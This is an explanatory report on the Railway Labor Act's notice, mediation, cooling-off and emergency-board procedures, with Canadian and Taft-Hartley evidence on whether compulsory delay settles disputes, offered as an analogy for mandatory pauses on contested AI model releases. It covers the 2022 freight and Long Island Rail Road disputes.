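# Mandatory mediation and cooling-off periods for contested AI deployments

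## How the Railway Labor Act delays and mediates disputes

Mandatory mediation requires the parties to a dispute to talk with a neutral's help, and a cooling-off period requires them to wait before either acts alone. The United States has used both on its railroads for a century under the Railway Labor Act (RLA), a 1926 statute that has also covered airlines since 1936. A compulsory pause and a neutral board might also help when developers, governments, workers or the public disagree about the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The Act covers only railroads and airlines, so it can serve only as an analogy for AI.

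A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Release means making a model available outside the developer, to selected partners or to the public. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. A developer that holds back a release may still be using the model every day.

### Origins of the Act

Federal law on railroad labor disputes goes back to 1888, according to the National Mediation Board's *Annual Performance and Accountability Report* (2025). The Transportation Act of 1920 returned the railroads to private control after the First World War and set up a Railroad Labor Board to rule on disputes. In 1922 the board authorized a pay cut for shopmen, who included carpenters and electricians, and some 400,000 workers went on strike. States and railroads sent armed troops against them, according to Little's article for the History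 Channel.

In 1924 President Calvin Coolidge invited railroad managers and unions to recommend a law. Two years later they presented a joint draft, and Congress passed it with no substantive changes, according to EBSCO's *Railway Labor Act of 1926*. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Chicago & North Western Railway v. United Transportation Union* (1971), treated the Act as an agreement between management and labor that Congress and the President had ratified. The Court also explained that the old board had lost its influence as a mediator because it also judged disputes. The drafters wanted a mediator with no power to judge, so that both sides would keep confiding in it. Donald Richberg, who spoke for the unions at the 1926 hearings, expected most of the law to work through "the power of persuasion."

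Congress has since changed the law's institutions and procedures more than its basic approach. In 1934 it created the National Mediation Board (NMB), the federal agency that mediates these disputes and decides when mediation ends. In 1981 it added a longer procedure for certain commuter railroads.

### Major and minor disputes

The long procedure applies only to major disputes, which are about making or changing a labor contract. Minor disputes, which are about what an existing contract means or how it applies, go to compulsory and binding arbitration before an adjustment board, and courts can forbid strikes over them.

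The labels "major" and "minor" don't depend on how much is at stake, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Consolidated Rail Corporation v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) showed. Conrail, a railroad, had always required its workers to take periodic medical examinations that included urine tests. In 1987 it announced that every such test would now include a drug screen. The unions argued that this was a new working condition, which Conrail could impose only after going through the major-dispute procedure. Conrail argued that its established right to examine workers already allowed the change.

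The Court found the question close and sided with Conrail. Under its test, a dispute is minor if the existing agreement "arguably" justifies the employer's action, and the employer may go ahead while the arbitrators consider the matter. The dispute is major only if the employer's claim is frivolous or obviously insubstantial, and then the employer must wait until it has exhausted the whole procedure. A court can enforce that wait by injunction without the usual showing of irreparable harm.

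The unions had proposed a middle way, in which the employer could ask the arbitrators to confirm its right but could not act until they did. The Court rejected this because it would penalize contracts that deliberately leave one side some discretion. That is a fair point about contracts, but the ruling lets an employer escape the waiting period altogether if it can plausibly describe a change as the use of an old right. The justices acknowledged that the burden of doing so is light. A pause on AI releases would need a threshold test of its own, since a developer could describe a new model as an update to one already available.

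### Notice and direct talks

Labor contracts under the Act become "amendable" on a set date instead of expiring, and the old terms stay in force until both sides accept new ones. A side that wants different terms must give at least thirty days' written notice. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in changing rates of pay, rules, and working conditions* then gives the two sides ten days to agree on a time and place to meet, and requires the first meeting to fall within the thirty days.

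The status-quo obligation now bars both sides from changing the disputed conditions while the procedure runs. The railroad or airline may not impose new pay or work rules, and the union may not strike. Courts have read the duty broadly, but it restrains only collective action. Under the U.S. Code, an individual worker may still quit, and no court may order anyone to work.

Only the parties take part at this stage, and they have a legal duty to "exert every reasonable effort" to reach agreement. In *Chicago & North Western*, the Supreme Court split five to four over how far courts should enforce that duty. The majority held that a judge could forbid a strike by a union that had negotiated without really trying to reach agreement, if no other remedy would work. It conceded that a party that likes the existing terms may compromise less if it hopes a court will keep postponing the other side's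 right to act. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the ruling would wreck the Act's design, in which each completed step adds a slightly different pressure to settle and the parties never return to an earlier one.

Talks end in an agreement, a request for mediation, or a breakdown. After a breakdown, both sides gain the right to self-help if ten days pass without either party requesting mediation or the NMB offering it. The union may then strike, and the employer may lock out workers or impose new terms. A party that prefers to wait can block this quick route to self-help, because one party's application is enough to start mediation.

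### Mediation without a time limit

The National Mediation Board (NMB) assigns a mediator when either party, or both, apply. It may also step in without an application if it finds a labor emergency. According to the NMB's *Mediation Overview & FAQ*, the agency can decide when and where the parties meet, for how long, and when they recess. It cannot impose terms, and it has no jurisdiction over complaints that one side is bargaining in bad faith or has broken the status quo; courts hear those complaints.

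Mediation has no deadline and ends when the parties agree or when the NMB concludes that all reasonable efforts have failed. SMART, a union that represents rail workers, marks this step "Unlimited duration" in the flow chart in its *Summary of Collective Bargaining Process under the Railway Labor Act*. The parties may ask the NMB to release them from mediation, but it does not have to agree.

*Local 808, Building Maintenance, Service and Railroad Workers v. National Mediation Board* (D.C. Cir. 1989) shows how strong that power is. Local 808 represented track workers at Metro-North, a commuter railroad in New York and Connecticut. In July 1985 the union asked for raises of twenty percent a year for three years, and the railroad offered two percent a year. Nine bargaining meetings produced no agreement. The union requested mediation in June 1986, and fourteen mediated sessions were held between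 October 1986 and February 1988. The workers then voted down the railroad's last offer by 411 to 12, and the railroad then made a worse one.

In April 1988 the union asked the NMB to end mediation, and the agency refused. The union sued, and in May 1989 a trial judge ordered the NMB to release the parties. The appeals court reversed that order over one judge's dissent. Judge Harry Edwards noted that no such order had ever survived to a final ruling. Under the standard he applied, a court could intervene only if the NMB's conduct amounted to "patent official bad faith."

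Courts defer to the NMB because a mediator learns in confidence how far each side would really go. If a judge could ask why the NMB still hoped for a settlement, an honest answer might expose those confidences and end the agency's usefulness to both sides. Courts may therefore ask for the objective facts of the mediation, such as what meetings took place, but not for the agency's reasons. This reasoning is persuasive as an account of mediation, but the deference leaves the side that wants change with almost no remedy when the NMB misjudges the prospects of agreement.

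The side that wants a change can wait for years. Another federal court, also in 1989, declined to order a release from mediation after three unsuccessful years and a further three-year break that the parties had agreed to. More recently, according to the National Mediation Board, New Jersey Transit and its locomotive engineers spent almost five years in mediation, went through two emergency boards, and settled only after a four-day strike. The *Local 808* opinion calls the power to hold parties in mediation "the key to the structure Congress established." In an AI dispute, the developer would usually be the side seeking a change, so it would usually have to wait.

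### The offer of arbitration and the thirty-day wait

Once the NMB decides that mediation has failed, it must immediately urge the parties to accept interest arbitration, in which arbitrators set the terms of the new contract. Usually each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. If they cannot agree, the NMB appoints the third. A court can set the award aside only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or a failure to follow the agreed terms of the arbitration.

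Either side may refuse arbitration, and the statute expressly provides that refusal breaches no legal duty. If one does, the National Mediation Board notifies both sides in writing that mediation has failed. The notice starts a cooling-off period, during which neither side may act unilaterally. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions of Mediation Board*, this period lasts thirty days unless, in that time, the parties agree to arbitrate or the President creates an emergency board.

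Mediation usually continues during the thirty days. The NMB calls the parties back, generally near the end of the period, for what it calls public interest meetings or "super mediation." Unlike in the months before, both sides now know when a strike or lockout becomes lawful.

### Presidential Emergency Boards

A Presidential Emergency Board (PEB) is a temporary neutral panel that investigates a dispute and reports on it. Creating one takes two decisions. First, the NMB must judge that the dispute threatens to interrupt interstate commerce enough to deprive a section of the country of "essential transportation service." The statute contains no test for this, as Welborn (2002) points out in *The Railway Labor Act*, a legal summary for Congress. The NMB has considered the effects on the whole economy, shippers and travelers, and military transport.

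The President then decides whether to appoint a board. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush rejected the NMB's recommendation to appoint one for Eastern Airlines hours before a strike deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Refuses to Intervene in Machinists' Threat of Strike Against Eastern Airlines*.

A board may have any number of members, but none may have a financial or other interest in a carrier or a union. It generally hears sworn testimony and reads written submissions, and it must report to the President within thirty days of its creation. The status quo continues through the investigation and for thirty days after the report. The usual delay is therefore sixty days, according to the National Mediation Board's *Presidential Emergency Boards*, and it replaces whatever remains of the earlier cooling-off period.

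Under the statute, the board investigates and reports. Its reports usually recommend settlement terms, but it cannot impose them. In a dispute in the 1960s, unions across the country demanded a raise of 25 cents an hour and six months' notice of layoffs. An emergency board recommended about ten cents and at least five days' notice, and every carrier accepted except the Florida East Coast Railway, where the unions struck in January 1963. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1966, nobody suggested that the railroad had broken the law by rejecting the board's terms. A PEB adds more time to the thirty-day wait and a public finding about what a fair settlement would look like.

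### Self-help or an act of Congress

When the last waiting period runs out, either side may turn to self-help. The union can strike or work strictly to rule, and the carrier can lock workers out or impose its own terms. Justice Douglas, writing for the Court in the Florida East Coast case, called the Act's procedures "purposely long and drawn out," in the hope that reason and practical considerations would produce a settlement in time. But the Act doesn't guarantee a settlement, because it doesn't require arbitration of major disputes.

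Even then, the old contract remains partly in force. Florida East Coast reopened within two weeks using supervisors and replacement workers, on terms very different from those in its union contracts. The Court allowed it to depart from those contracts only where this was truly necessary to run trains with an inexperienced or smaller workforce. Otherwise, Douglas reasoned, a carrier might provoke a strike over wages to escape the rest of the contract.

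Congress can also intervene, although the Act does not include legislation among its steps. Congress's authority comes from its constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce, which the Supreme Court applied to railroad wage disputes in 1917, nine years before the Act. The remedies vary widely in Welborn's examples. In 1986 Congress ordered sixty more days of cooling off in a dispute at the Maine Central Railroad. In 1992 it sent disputes at Amtrak and Conrail to arbitration. On other occasions it has ordered a new emergency board or required the parties to accept the last one's recommendations. *The Railway Labor Act and Congressional Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) describes how, in 2022, Congress imposed contracts that the members of four freight unions had voted down.

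### The longer track for commuter railroads

Section 9a of the Act, added in 1981, covers publicly funded and publicly operated commuter railroads. These disputes go through the same notice, talks, mediation and release. Local 808 wanted its release from mediation so that it could reach the Section 9a boards. After release, different rules govern who can demand a board, how long the freeze lasts, and what a second board does.

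If the President has not already appointed a board, either party can request one, and so can the governor of any state the service runs through. The President must then create it, even if nobody has found a threat to essential transportation. Under the statute, the status quo holds for 120 days from the board's creation, although the NMB's web page implies a shorter first stage. If the parties have not settled within 60 days of the board's creation, the NMB holds a public hearing at which each must explain why it has not accepted the board's recommendations.

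After the 120 days, either party or a governor can request a second board, which the President must also appoint. This board uses final-offer selection, meaning it must choose one side's last offer without altering it. The parties have thirty days to submit their offers, and the board then has thirty days to choose the "most reasonable" one. The freeze continues for sixty days after the board's report. The two stages total 240 days, plus any gap between the request for the second board and its creation. In the Long Island Rail Road dispute, the unions asked for the extra time, according to Trains' *LIRR unions request second Presidential Emergency Board*.

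Neither side has to accept the offer the second board selects, but refusing can cost money. If the board picks the railroad's offer and the employees stop work after the sixty days, the employees lose their railroad unemployment benefits for as long as the stoppage lasts. If the board picks the employees' offer, the railroad refuses it and the employees strike, the railroad loses any payments due under mutual-aid agreements with other carriers. The U.S. Code sets no other penalty for rejecting the chosen offer, so a railroad without a mutual-aid agreement faces none, and a union can still strike if it is willing to go without the benefits.

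### How long each step lasts

The table gives the limits for a dispute that the parties do not settle along the way. They can end the process at any point by reaching an agreement.

| Step | Who or what ends it | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and direct talks | Either party, by applying for mediation | 30 days' notice before any change | None |
| NMB mediation | The NMB | None | None |
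| Offer of arbitration | Either party, by refusing | None | None |
| Cooling-off period | The calendar, or the creation of a PEB | 30 days, or less if a PEB begins | 30 days |
| PEB, ordinary track | The calendar | 30 days after the report, which may come early | Generally 60 days |
| First board, commuter track | The calendar | 120 days | 120 days |
| Second board, commuter track | The calendar | 60 days after the report, which may come early | 120 days |
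| Self-help | A settlement or an act of Congress | None | None |

Mediation differs from the other rows with no maximum because neither party can leave it without the other's agreement or the NMB's consent. Either party can leave direct talks by applying for mediation, and either can end the arbitration stage by refusing the offer. The waits after release are comparatively short, at thirty days if no board is appointed, up to about ninety with an ordinary PEB, and up to about 270 on a commuter railroad.

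The national freight bargaining round that began in 2025 was the shortest in decades at eighteen months, and the previous four averaged more than three years, according to figures from the railroads' bargaining committee published by Progressive Railroading. The fixed waiting periods can account for only a few months of a three-year round. The parties spent most of the rest in direct talks and mediation, with the old terms in force.

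## Whether compulsory delay settles labor disputes

Defenders of the Railway Labor Act think the long wait it imposes helps the parties settle. Critics think the wait mainly postpones settlement and favors whichever side is content with the existing terms. The National Mediation Board publishes caseload figures, but better evidence comes from Canadian provinces with different strike laws and from the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 US law that lets a president seek an eighty-day halt to a strike.

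### The case for making both sides wait

A company usually knows better than its union how much it can afford to pay, and it has a reason to say it can't pay more even when it can. *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) models strikes as a result of this problem. In the model, a company that sits through a costly strike gives the union evidence that it really can't pay more, and the union then settles for less. Since strikes happen because the union is unsure, anything that conveys the same information with smaller losses than a strike should prevent some of them. A mediator who talks to both sides in confidence might do this. A cooling-off period might too, because the union can keep working under the old contract while it watches whether the company concedes.

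The model, however, predicts only a modest gain from waiting. A company loses less by operating at the old wage during a delay than by losing production in a strike, so its willingness to wait is weaker evidence of its resolve. A ten-day cooling-off period should therefore shorten any later strike by fewer than ten days. The parties might learn more from a pause before an AI release if someone uses the time to test the AI system, since test results don't depend on one side proving its resolve by losing money.

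Mediators also resolve side issues. According to the National Mediation Board, its mediators settled old grievances that were straining contract talks in the 2025 fiscal year and saved the cost of arbitrating them. In conciliation, Canada's form of compulsory mediation, a government officer tries to help the parties settle, then tells the labor minister which items they have agreed on and which they still dispute.

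Some Canadian jurisdictions have added a second stage, a board with a neutral chair and one representative from each side. The board publishes its recommendations to put pressure on the parties. The US senators who backed the Taft-Hartley Act had a similar hope in 1947, when their committee predicted that "the force of public opinion" would end most disputes within the eighty days. A Presidential Emergency Board also relies on publicity.

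Defenders also point out that trains and planes keep running during the delay. The NMB's chairman, Loren Sweatt, credits the agency with helping to keep labor peace in an industry of 150 commercial airlines, 500 railroads and more than 725,000 employees. Business groups outside transport want the same protection. In October 2024, manufacturers and retailers urged President Biden to suspend a strike by 45,000 dockworkers that had closed 36 ports, but he refused, according to Transport Topics' *Why Biden Says He Won't Invoke Taft-Hartley in Port Strike*. This argument is the hardest for critics to answer, because even if delay never causes a settlement, passengers and shippers, who have no part in the negotiations, still get service while it lasts.

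### The case against

A compulsory delay that freezes existing terms helps the side that prefers them. When prices are rising, that side is usually the employer, because the old wage buys less each month. Representative Fogarty of Rhode Island made this objection in the 1947 House debate on Taft-Hartley, warning that workers would have to "bargain and bargain and bargain interminably" while the cost of food and clothing climbed. But if an old contract guarantees crew sizes that a railroad wants to cut, the union gains from every month of delay.

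Justice William O. Douglas made a well-known statement of the complaint during the 1959 steel strike. About 500,000 steelworkers had been on strike since July when a federal court ordered them back to work in October. The Supreme Court upheld the order, and Douglas wrote in dissent that they were returning "on terms dictated by the industry." He also objected that the order was too broad, because the government's case rested largely on military needs and he thought the absence of perhaps 5,000 or 10,000 workers might account for the whole danger.

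Delay may not calm people down. *Death by Lethal Injunction* (LeRoy and Johnson, 2001) drew on a study of steel bargaining that the US Labor Department had commissioned forty years earlier from a team led by Harvard business professor E. Robert Livernash. The team thought employees forced to wait were as likely to become "warmer" as cooler. It also doubted that early intervention by neutrals would help when the parties had not asked for them. Canadian critics similarly complained that conciliation gave both sides time to prepare for a strike and got in the way of serious direct talks.

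The Livernash study also concluded that if officials offer another route to settlement, the parties "will almost inevitably turn to the alternative" instead of settling for themselves. A 1951 *Harvard Law Review* comment described the same problem under Taft-Hartley. When a president appointed a board of inquiry before the strike date, the parties often stopped negotiating until the court issued its injunction. They had no reason to make their last concessions before a deadline that they expected the government to postpone.

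Labor scholars call this reluctance the chilling effect when the next stage is arbitration. Suppose a union asks for a 6 percent raise, the employer offers 2 percent, and both expect an arbitrator to split the difference at 4. If the union comes down to 5 and the employer doesn't move, the midpoint falls to 3.5, so the union loses half a point by conceding. Each side therefore does better by holding its position until arbitration. Final-offer selection, which the second emergency board uses in commuter rail disputes, weakens this incentive because the neutral must choose one side's offer, and an extreme offer is more likely to lose.

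The narcotic effect appears over several rounds of bargaining. Parties that have let an arbitrator write one contract come to rely on arbitration for the next, partly because negotiators can then blame the arbitrator for an unpopular result. The effect is hard to prove, because two parties with a bad relationship would keep returning to arbitration even if past use did not make them more likely to use it again.

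The RLA doesn't require arbitration of major disputes, so both ideas apply to it only by extension. An emergency board can still chill bargaining if the parties expect its recommendations to fall between their positions. Congress can have the same effect. It has repeatedly ended rail disputes after the emergency board stage, "each time to prevent a strike," according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), and a railroad or union that expects Congress to impose the board's terms has little reason to offer anything better.

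### What the mediation figures can show

The National Mediation Board began the 2025 fiscal year with 50 open mediation cases, took in 20 more and closed 28, which left 42. The closed cases covered more than 24,000 workers. Over the five years to 2025, the Board handled an average of about 80 cases a year and closed 31 of them. The chairman's letter in the Board's report describes all 28 cases closed in 2025 as ending in a ratified agreement "without any interruption to service," but the report's list of agreements includes the one at New Jersey Transit, which followed a four-day strike.

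These counts are weak evidence of how often mediation succeeds. The number of closed cases in 2025 equals the number of ratified agreements, which suggests that the agency closes a case only when the parties ratify a contract. If so, every closed case is a success by definition. The National Mediation Board (2024) conceded that "not all mediation ends in a ratifiable agreement," but its example was New Jersey Transit, which signed an agreement the following year.

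About 50 mediation cases are open at any time and about 31 close each year, so by a rough estimate the average case lasts a little over a year and a half. That average covers both small and large employers, and the worst cases, such as New Jersey Transit's, last far longer.

Crediting the procedure with its settlements requires knowing how many of these disputes would have ended peacefully anyway. Most contract talks do. In 1975 railroads, airlines and their unions had about 1,000 agreements open for negotiation, and only 230 needed the NMB's help, according to figures quoted in Rosenberg Daneri's *Lost Solidarity, Lost Profits*. The parties to the other 770 or so managed without a mediator, although they knew they would face the long procedure if talks failed.

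Cramton and colleagues report that about 10 percent of contract negotiations in the US private sector between 1970 and 1989 led to a strike. Most of those employers were outside the RLA, under a law that requires sixty days' notice but gives no agency anything like the NMB's power to hold the parties in mediation. A procedure with no effect could therefore have had a settlement rate of about 90 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mediators, since the disputes that reach them are probably harder than average.

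A long decline in railroad or airline strikes wouldn't show whether compulsory delay settles disputes either. Across the US economy, strikes and lockouts that idled at least 1,000 workers fell from 381 in 1970 to 17 in 1999, according to the government series that LeRoy and Johnson reproduce. Whatever caused that fall would have reduced strikes on railroads too. A proper test would compare similar negotiations with and without a compulsory wait, which the RLA makes impossible because it covers every railroad and airline in the country.

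### The Canadian evidence

Canada allows a better comparison, because each province writes most of its own labor law and many have changed theirs. In 1967, for example, Alberta required two-stage conciliation followed by a two-week cooling-off period, while Saskatchewan required neither for much of the 1970s.

Cramton and colleagues used these differences to study 4,340 Canadian private-sector negotiations settled between January 1967 and March 1993. Each covered at least 500 workers, and none were in construction. About 16 percent of the negotiations led to a strike, and the average strike lasted 59 days. The researchers estimated how the chance of a strike changed with the laws in force, after allowing for region, industry, union, year, season and the previous round of bargaining. To estimate the laws' effect on wages, they compared each bargaining unit with itself over time.

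| Law | Change in the chance of a strike | Change in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| Conciliation by an officer | 1.5 points lower, not significant | 2.8% higher, not significant |
| Conciliation by an officer and a board | 3.7 points lower, not significant | 2.0% higher, not significant |
| Cooling-off period, per ten days | 0.8 points lower, not significant | 4.2% lower, significant |
| Compulsory strike vote | 7.5 points lower, significant | 0.9% higher, not significant |
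| Vote on the employer's last offer, at its request | 4.0 points higher, not significant | 1.4% higher, significant |
| Right to agree to reopen a contract during its term | 6.2 points lower, weakly significant | 0.3% lower, not significant |

Cramton and colleagues conclude that conciliation and cooling-off periods were "largely ineffective at reducing strike activity," but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fairly large benefit. Together, two-stage conciliation and a two-week wait lowered the estimated chance of a strike by 4.8 percentage points, a reduction of nearly a third in a country where 16 percent of negotiations led to a strike. For two-stage conciliation alone, the data are consistent with anything from a cut of about 14 points to a rise of about 7.

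The delays also did not clearly shorten the strikes that did occur. Conciliation was associated with longer strikes in most estimates, though these estimates were usually imprecise. It may have prevented the short, easily settled strikes and left the longer ones. Cooling-off periods had no measurable effect on strike length.

The wage result is the most awkward for defenders of delay, because a waiting period is supposed to be neutral and each ten days of it was associated with wages about 4 percent lower. Cramton and colleagues estimate that an average 59-day strike cost a union about 4.7 percent. Their theory had predicted that a cooling-off period would lower wages only slightly, so the size of the effect is suspicious, and other differences between provinces may explain part of it. The Canadian periods also lasted only two to twenty-one days, so the figure should not be extrapolated to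 an American mediation lasting years. Still, the result supports the critics' claim that delay changes the terms of a settlement as well as its date.

Laws requiring strike votes did much better than laws requiring a waiting period. They allow a strike only after a majority of voting members approve it, and they were associated with about seven fewer strikes per hundred negotiations. Cramton and colleagues infer that union leaders had been starting some strikes without majority support. In the larger set of all Canadian strikes, compulsory votes were also associated with shorter strikes. The saving was about $0.8 million per negotiation in 1993 Canadian dollars.

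The study also found that the chance of a strike was about 7 percentage points higher if the parties had used conciliation in their previous round of bargaining, and nearly 9 points higher if they had used mediation. This pattern could reflect the narcotic effect, in which parties come to depend on outsiders, or a lasting lack of trust between the same company and union. Cramton and colleagues prefer an explanation closer to the lack of trust.

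Their explanation for why the delays failed is that parties already adopt conciliation or a pause voluntarily when it would help them, so a law adds only cases in which these steps won't help. This is plausible for a company and a union, which both lose money in a strike. It is less plausible when the people at risk are outside the negotiation, as they would often be in a dispute over an AI release. A developer may have no reason of its own to pause for their sake.

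Other researchers, studying different years, have reached different answers. In studies published in 1986 and 1989, Gunderson, Kervin and Reid found that conciliation significantly reduced strikes. Cramton and colleagues reproduced that result for 1971 to 1985, but the effect shrank and lost its significance when they extended the period to 1967–1993. That sensitivity to the choice of years makes the result weak support for a law. All of this work also has the problem that provinces may pass strike laws because strikes are rising or falling. Cramton and colleagues assume that they don't, but when they informally checked this assumption for bans on replacement workers, they found that strikes had been more frequent in the years before a ban.

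Later evidence also counts against the idea that legislators can prevent strikes by changing bargaining rules. Campolieti, Hebdon and Dachis (2014), in *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strike Activity and Wage Settlements*, examined Canadian private-sector bargaining from 1978 to 2008 and found that the laws had no statistically significant effect on how often strikes occurred. Some of the laws did affect how long strikes lasted and the wages agreed on. This fits the earlier finding on cooling-off periods but does not support the seven-point effect of strike votes.

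### Eighty-day injunctions under the Taft-Hartley Act

Taft-Hartley covers most private employers outside railroads and airlines. In *The Operation of the National Emergency Provisions*, Rehmus called the law a "vast experiment in governmental regulation of industrial relations." The act delays only strikes that a president thinks would "imperil the national health or safety."

The Congressional Research Service's *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley’s National Emergency Provisions* (2023) sets out the steps in those provisions. The president appoints a board of inquiry, which reports on the facts. The attorney general may then ask a federal court for an injunction against the strike or lockout. If the court grants it, the parties must try to settle during the next eighty days. After sixty days the board reports again, and the workers vote on the employer's last offer. If they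 reject it, the injunction ends and they may strike.

Unlike an emergency board under the RLA, a board of inquiry may not recommend terms. It also works much faster, and some boards in the 1960s finished their investigations in less than a day. The parties know roughly when they will be free to act, which they never know in NMB mediation. Congress has never imposed a settlement in one of these disputes, so the parties have less reason to wait for one.

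Presidents have used the procedure 37 times. The most detailed count of the results is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Emergency Disputes* (1969), which covers the first 29 disputes, from 1947 to 1968. Those disputes directly involved about two million workers, and courts issued injunctions in 25 of them. The injunctions stopped or prevented a strike in every case except the coal dispute of 1949–50. The law was therefore very effective at keeping people at work for eighty days.

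The eighty-day delay was less effective at producing agreements. Twenty-three of the disputes involved both an injunction and a strike at some stage. The parties settled 13 of these (57 percent) during the eighty days and three more afterward without another strike, bringing the total to 70 percent. In the other seven, the workers struck after the injunction expired. A claim on the History News Network that the eighty days are enough 70 percent of the time matches this record only if the three later settlements are included. For the full set of 37 disputes, Transport Topics, citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that the parties worked out their differences about half the time and that workers went ahead with a strike nine times.

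Even the 13 quick settlements don't prove that the pause worked. In most of the disputes, workers were already on strike when the court ordered them to stop, in some cases for up to four months. By then both sides had learned a good deal about how long the other could hold out, and some might have settled just as soon if the strike had continued.

The eighty-day delay did little to settle one early dispute. In March 1948 a court blocked a threatened strike over pay and sick leave at the Oak Ridge atomic laboratory in Tennessee. Two months later the board of inquiry found that the parties' positions had not changed, and in early June the workers rejected the employer's last offer by 771 votes to 26. On June 11, after nearly twelve weeks, the court lifted the injunction, which left the workers free to strike. The parties reached an agreement four days later. The earlier talks may have helped,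 but the timing suggests that the freedom to strike mattered more than the delay.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fifteen votes on the employer's last offer. Workers rejected the offer in twelve, and the other three had no official result. Union members seem to treat such a ballot as a vote of confidence in their own negotiators. In the Canadian votes that were associated with fewer strikes, members instead voted on whether to strike.

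The dockworkers of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts are the best example of something like a narcotic effect. Over two decades, they and their employers negotiated nine contracts and two mid-contract wage increases, and needed the emergency procedure seven times. Their industry also had six of the seven disputes, across all industries, that ended only after a new strike. The two sides clearly hadn't learned to settle without the procedure, despite using it repeatedly. It is harder to say whether the procedure made them worse at settling, because dock bargaining may have been difficult anyway.

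LeRoy and Johnson think the injunctions did lasting damage to unions. They report that after a court intervened, strong unions in steel, shipping and the docks nearly always lost the strike and had to give ground in bargaining, and that they also lost public sympathy. This agrees with the Canadian wage result. Their larger claim, that some thirty injunctions helped cause the national decline in strikes, is more doubtful. Strikes did begin a long decline soon after President Carter went to court over a coal strike in 1978, but much else was changing for unions in those years.

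LeRoy and Johnson are more convincing on how much the delays benefited the public. Two Labor Department studies, of steel in 1961 and of the docks in 1970, concluded that people had seriously exaggerated the economic damage from strikes. Customers stocked up before strikes they saw coming, and production caught up afterward. Neumann and Reder (1981) studied strikes in 63 manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1977 and found no effect on output in 38 of them. But LeRoy and Johnson acknowledge that strikes do more damage when the product can't be stored. Nobody can stockpile a commuter train or a flight, so the argument for keeping service running is stronger under the Railway Labor Act (RLA) than it was in steel.

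The procedure was last used in 2002, after West Coast port employers locked out members of the International Longshore and Warehouse Union at 29 ports. President George W. Bush appointed a board of inquiry in October, citing the harm to trade and to the movement of military supplies. The two sides reached a tentative agreement in November, within the eighty days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The UAW-Automakers Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley’s National Emergency Provisions* (2023).

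Defenders can fairly count that as a success, but the same employers and union later settled a dispute without the procedure. Their contract expired in 2014, work at the ports slowed, and the Obama administration discussed appointing a board. Instead, Labor Secretary Thomas Perez joined the talks, and the parties reached an agreement in 2015. The possibility of a board and an injunction may have helped him somewhat.

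## Two rail disputes that went through the whole procedure

Two recent American disputes went through the whole Railway Labor Act (RLA) procedure. They can show how a neutral board's report affects a particular negotiation, which strike statistics are too coarse to do. The national freight dispute ended in December 2022, when Congress imposed a contract. The dispute at the Long Island Rail Road, a commuter line into New York City, ended in May 2026 with a three-day strike and a settlement. New Jersey Transit, where engineers struck in 2025 after a board had sided with the railroad, is a useful comparison.

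### The national freight dispute

The major freight railroads and twelve unions began direct talks in November 2019 over pay, benefits, workloads and duty schedules. By February 2022 the unions had applied for mediation, according to the Congressional Research Service, and by mid-July mediation had failed. On July 15 President Biden created Presidential Emergency Board (PEB) 250.

The board reported on August 16. It recommended raises totaling 24 percent from 2020 through 2024, $5,000 in bonuses and one more personal day a year. It also recommended lifting the cap on employees' monthly health plan contributions, which favored the railroads. It recommended that the unions withdraw their proposal for paid sick leave.

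The Biden administration joined the talks, and the two sides reached a tentative agreement on September 15, thirty days after the report and just as the cooling-off period was running out. The agreement kept the 24 percent raise and left out paid sick leave. The railroads' trade association said the raise would bring workers an average of $11,000 on ratification. The agreement also reportedly extended the cooling-off period until union members had voted.

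Eight unions ratified their contracts. Track maintenance workers, who belong to the third-largest rail union, voted theirs down on October 10, and the signalmen and boilermakers did the same over the next five weeks. Train crews in a fourth union, SMART's transportation division, also voted no, though its yardmasters voted yes. A national strike could have begun on December 9.

Congress acted first, and Biden signed its law on December 2. The law made the tentative agreements binding even on the unions whose members had rejected them, which in effect imposed PEB 250's recommendations. The House had also passed a separate measure on sick leave, but it failed in the Senate, where it received 52 votes to 43 and needed 60.

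Neither side gained much over the board's recommendations by continuing the dispute. The workers got the 24 percent raise without paid sick leave, as the board had recommended in August, and the railroads avoided a strike. The four unions that voted no lost the right to strike a week before they could have used it. PEB 250 mainly influenced Congress, by giving it a finished set of terms to impose at short notice. The board's position on sick leave stood even though most senators who voted wanted to change it.

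### How Congress has intervened

In November 2022, ten days before Biden signed the freight law, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce counted eighteen times that Congress had intervened in rail disputes since the RLA was enacted, all between 1963 and 1994. The table sorts them by what Congress did.

| What Congress ordered | Number | Years |
|---|---|---|
| More time, a new inquiry, or both | 8 | 1967 (twice), 1970, 1973, 1986, 1987, 1988, 1994 |
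| A binding decision by arbitrators or a special board | 4 | 1963, 1967, 1991, 1992 |
| An emergency board's recommendations | 3 | 1982, 1986, 1988 |
| Specific pay increases, with a report on the remaining issues | 2 | 1970, 1971 |
| An agreement that one union had not ratified | 1 | 1970 |

Some of these laws dealt with the same dispute, including all three from 1967. Extra time alone seldom produced a settlement. After five of the eight laws in the top row, Congress passed another within about two months. In the 1994 Soo Line dispute, however, the parties settled during a four-month extension. Disputes that reach Congress are unusually hard to settle, but this record is consistent with the weak Canadian results for cooling-off periods.

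The closest precedent for 2022 is the law of April 1970, which imposed an agreement on the only union that had failed to ratify it. Eleven of the eighteen laws covered all or most of the major railroads. Only one, the 1987 law on the Long Island Rail Road, dealt with a commuter railroad alone. Commuter railroads and their unions therefore have less reason to expect Congress to settle their disputes.

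### Three years of talks on Long Island

The Long Island Rail Road belongs to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), a New York State authority that also runs New York City's subways and buses. Five unions negotiated as a coalition representing about 3,500 workers, roughly half of the railroad's unionized workforce. One of them, TCU/IAM (2026), dates the bargaining round to 2022. The unions served their first formal notices in May 2023, according to the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 253* (2025).

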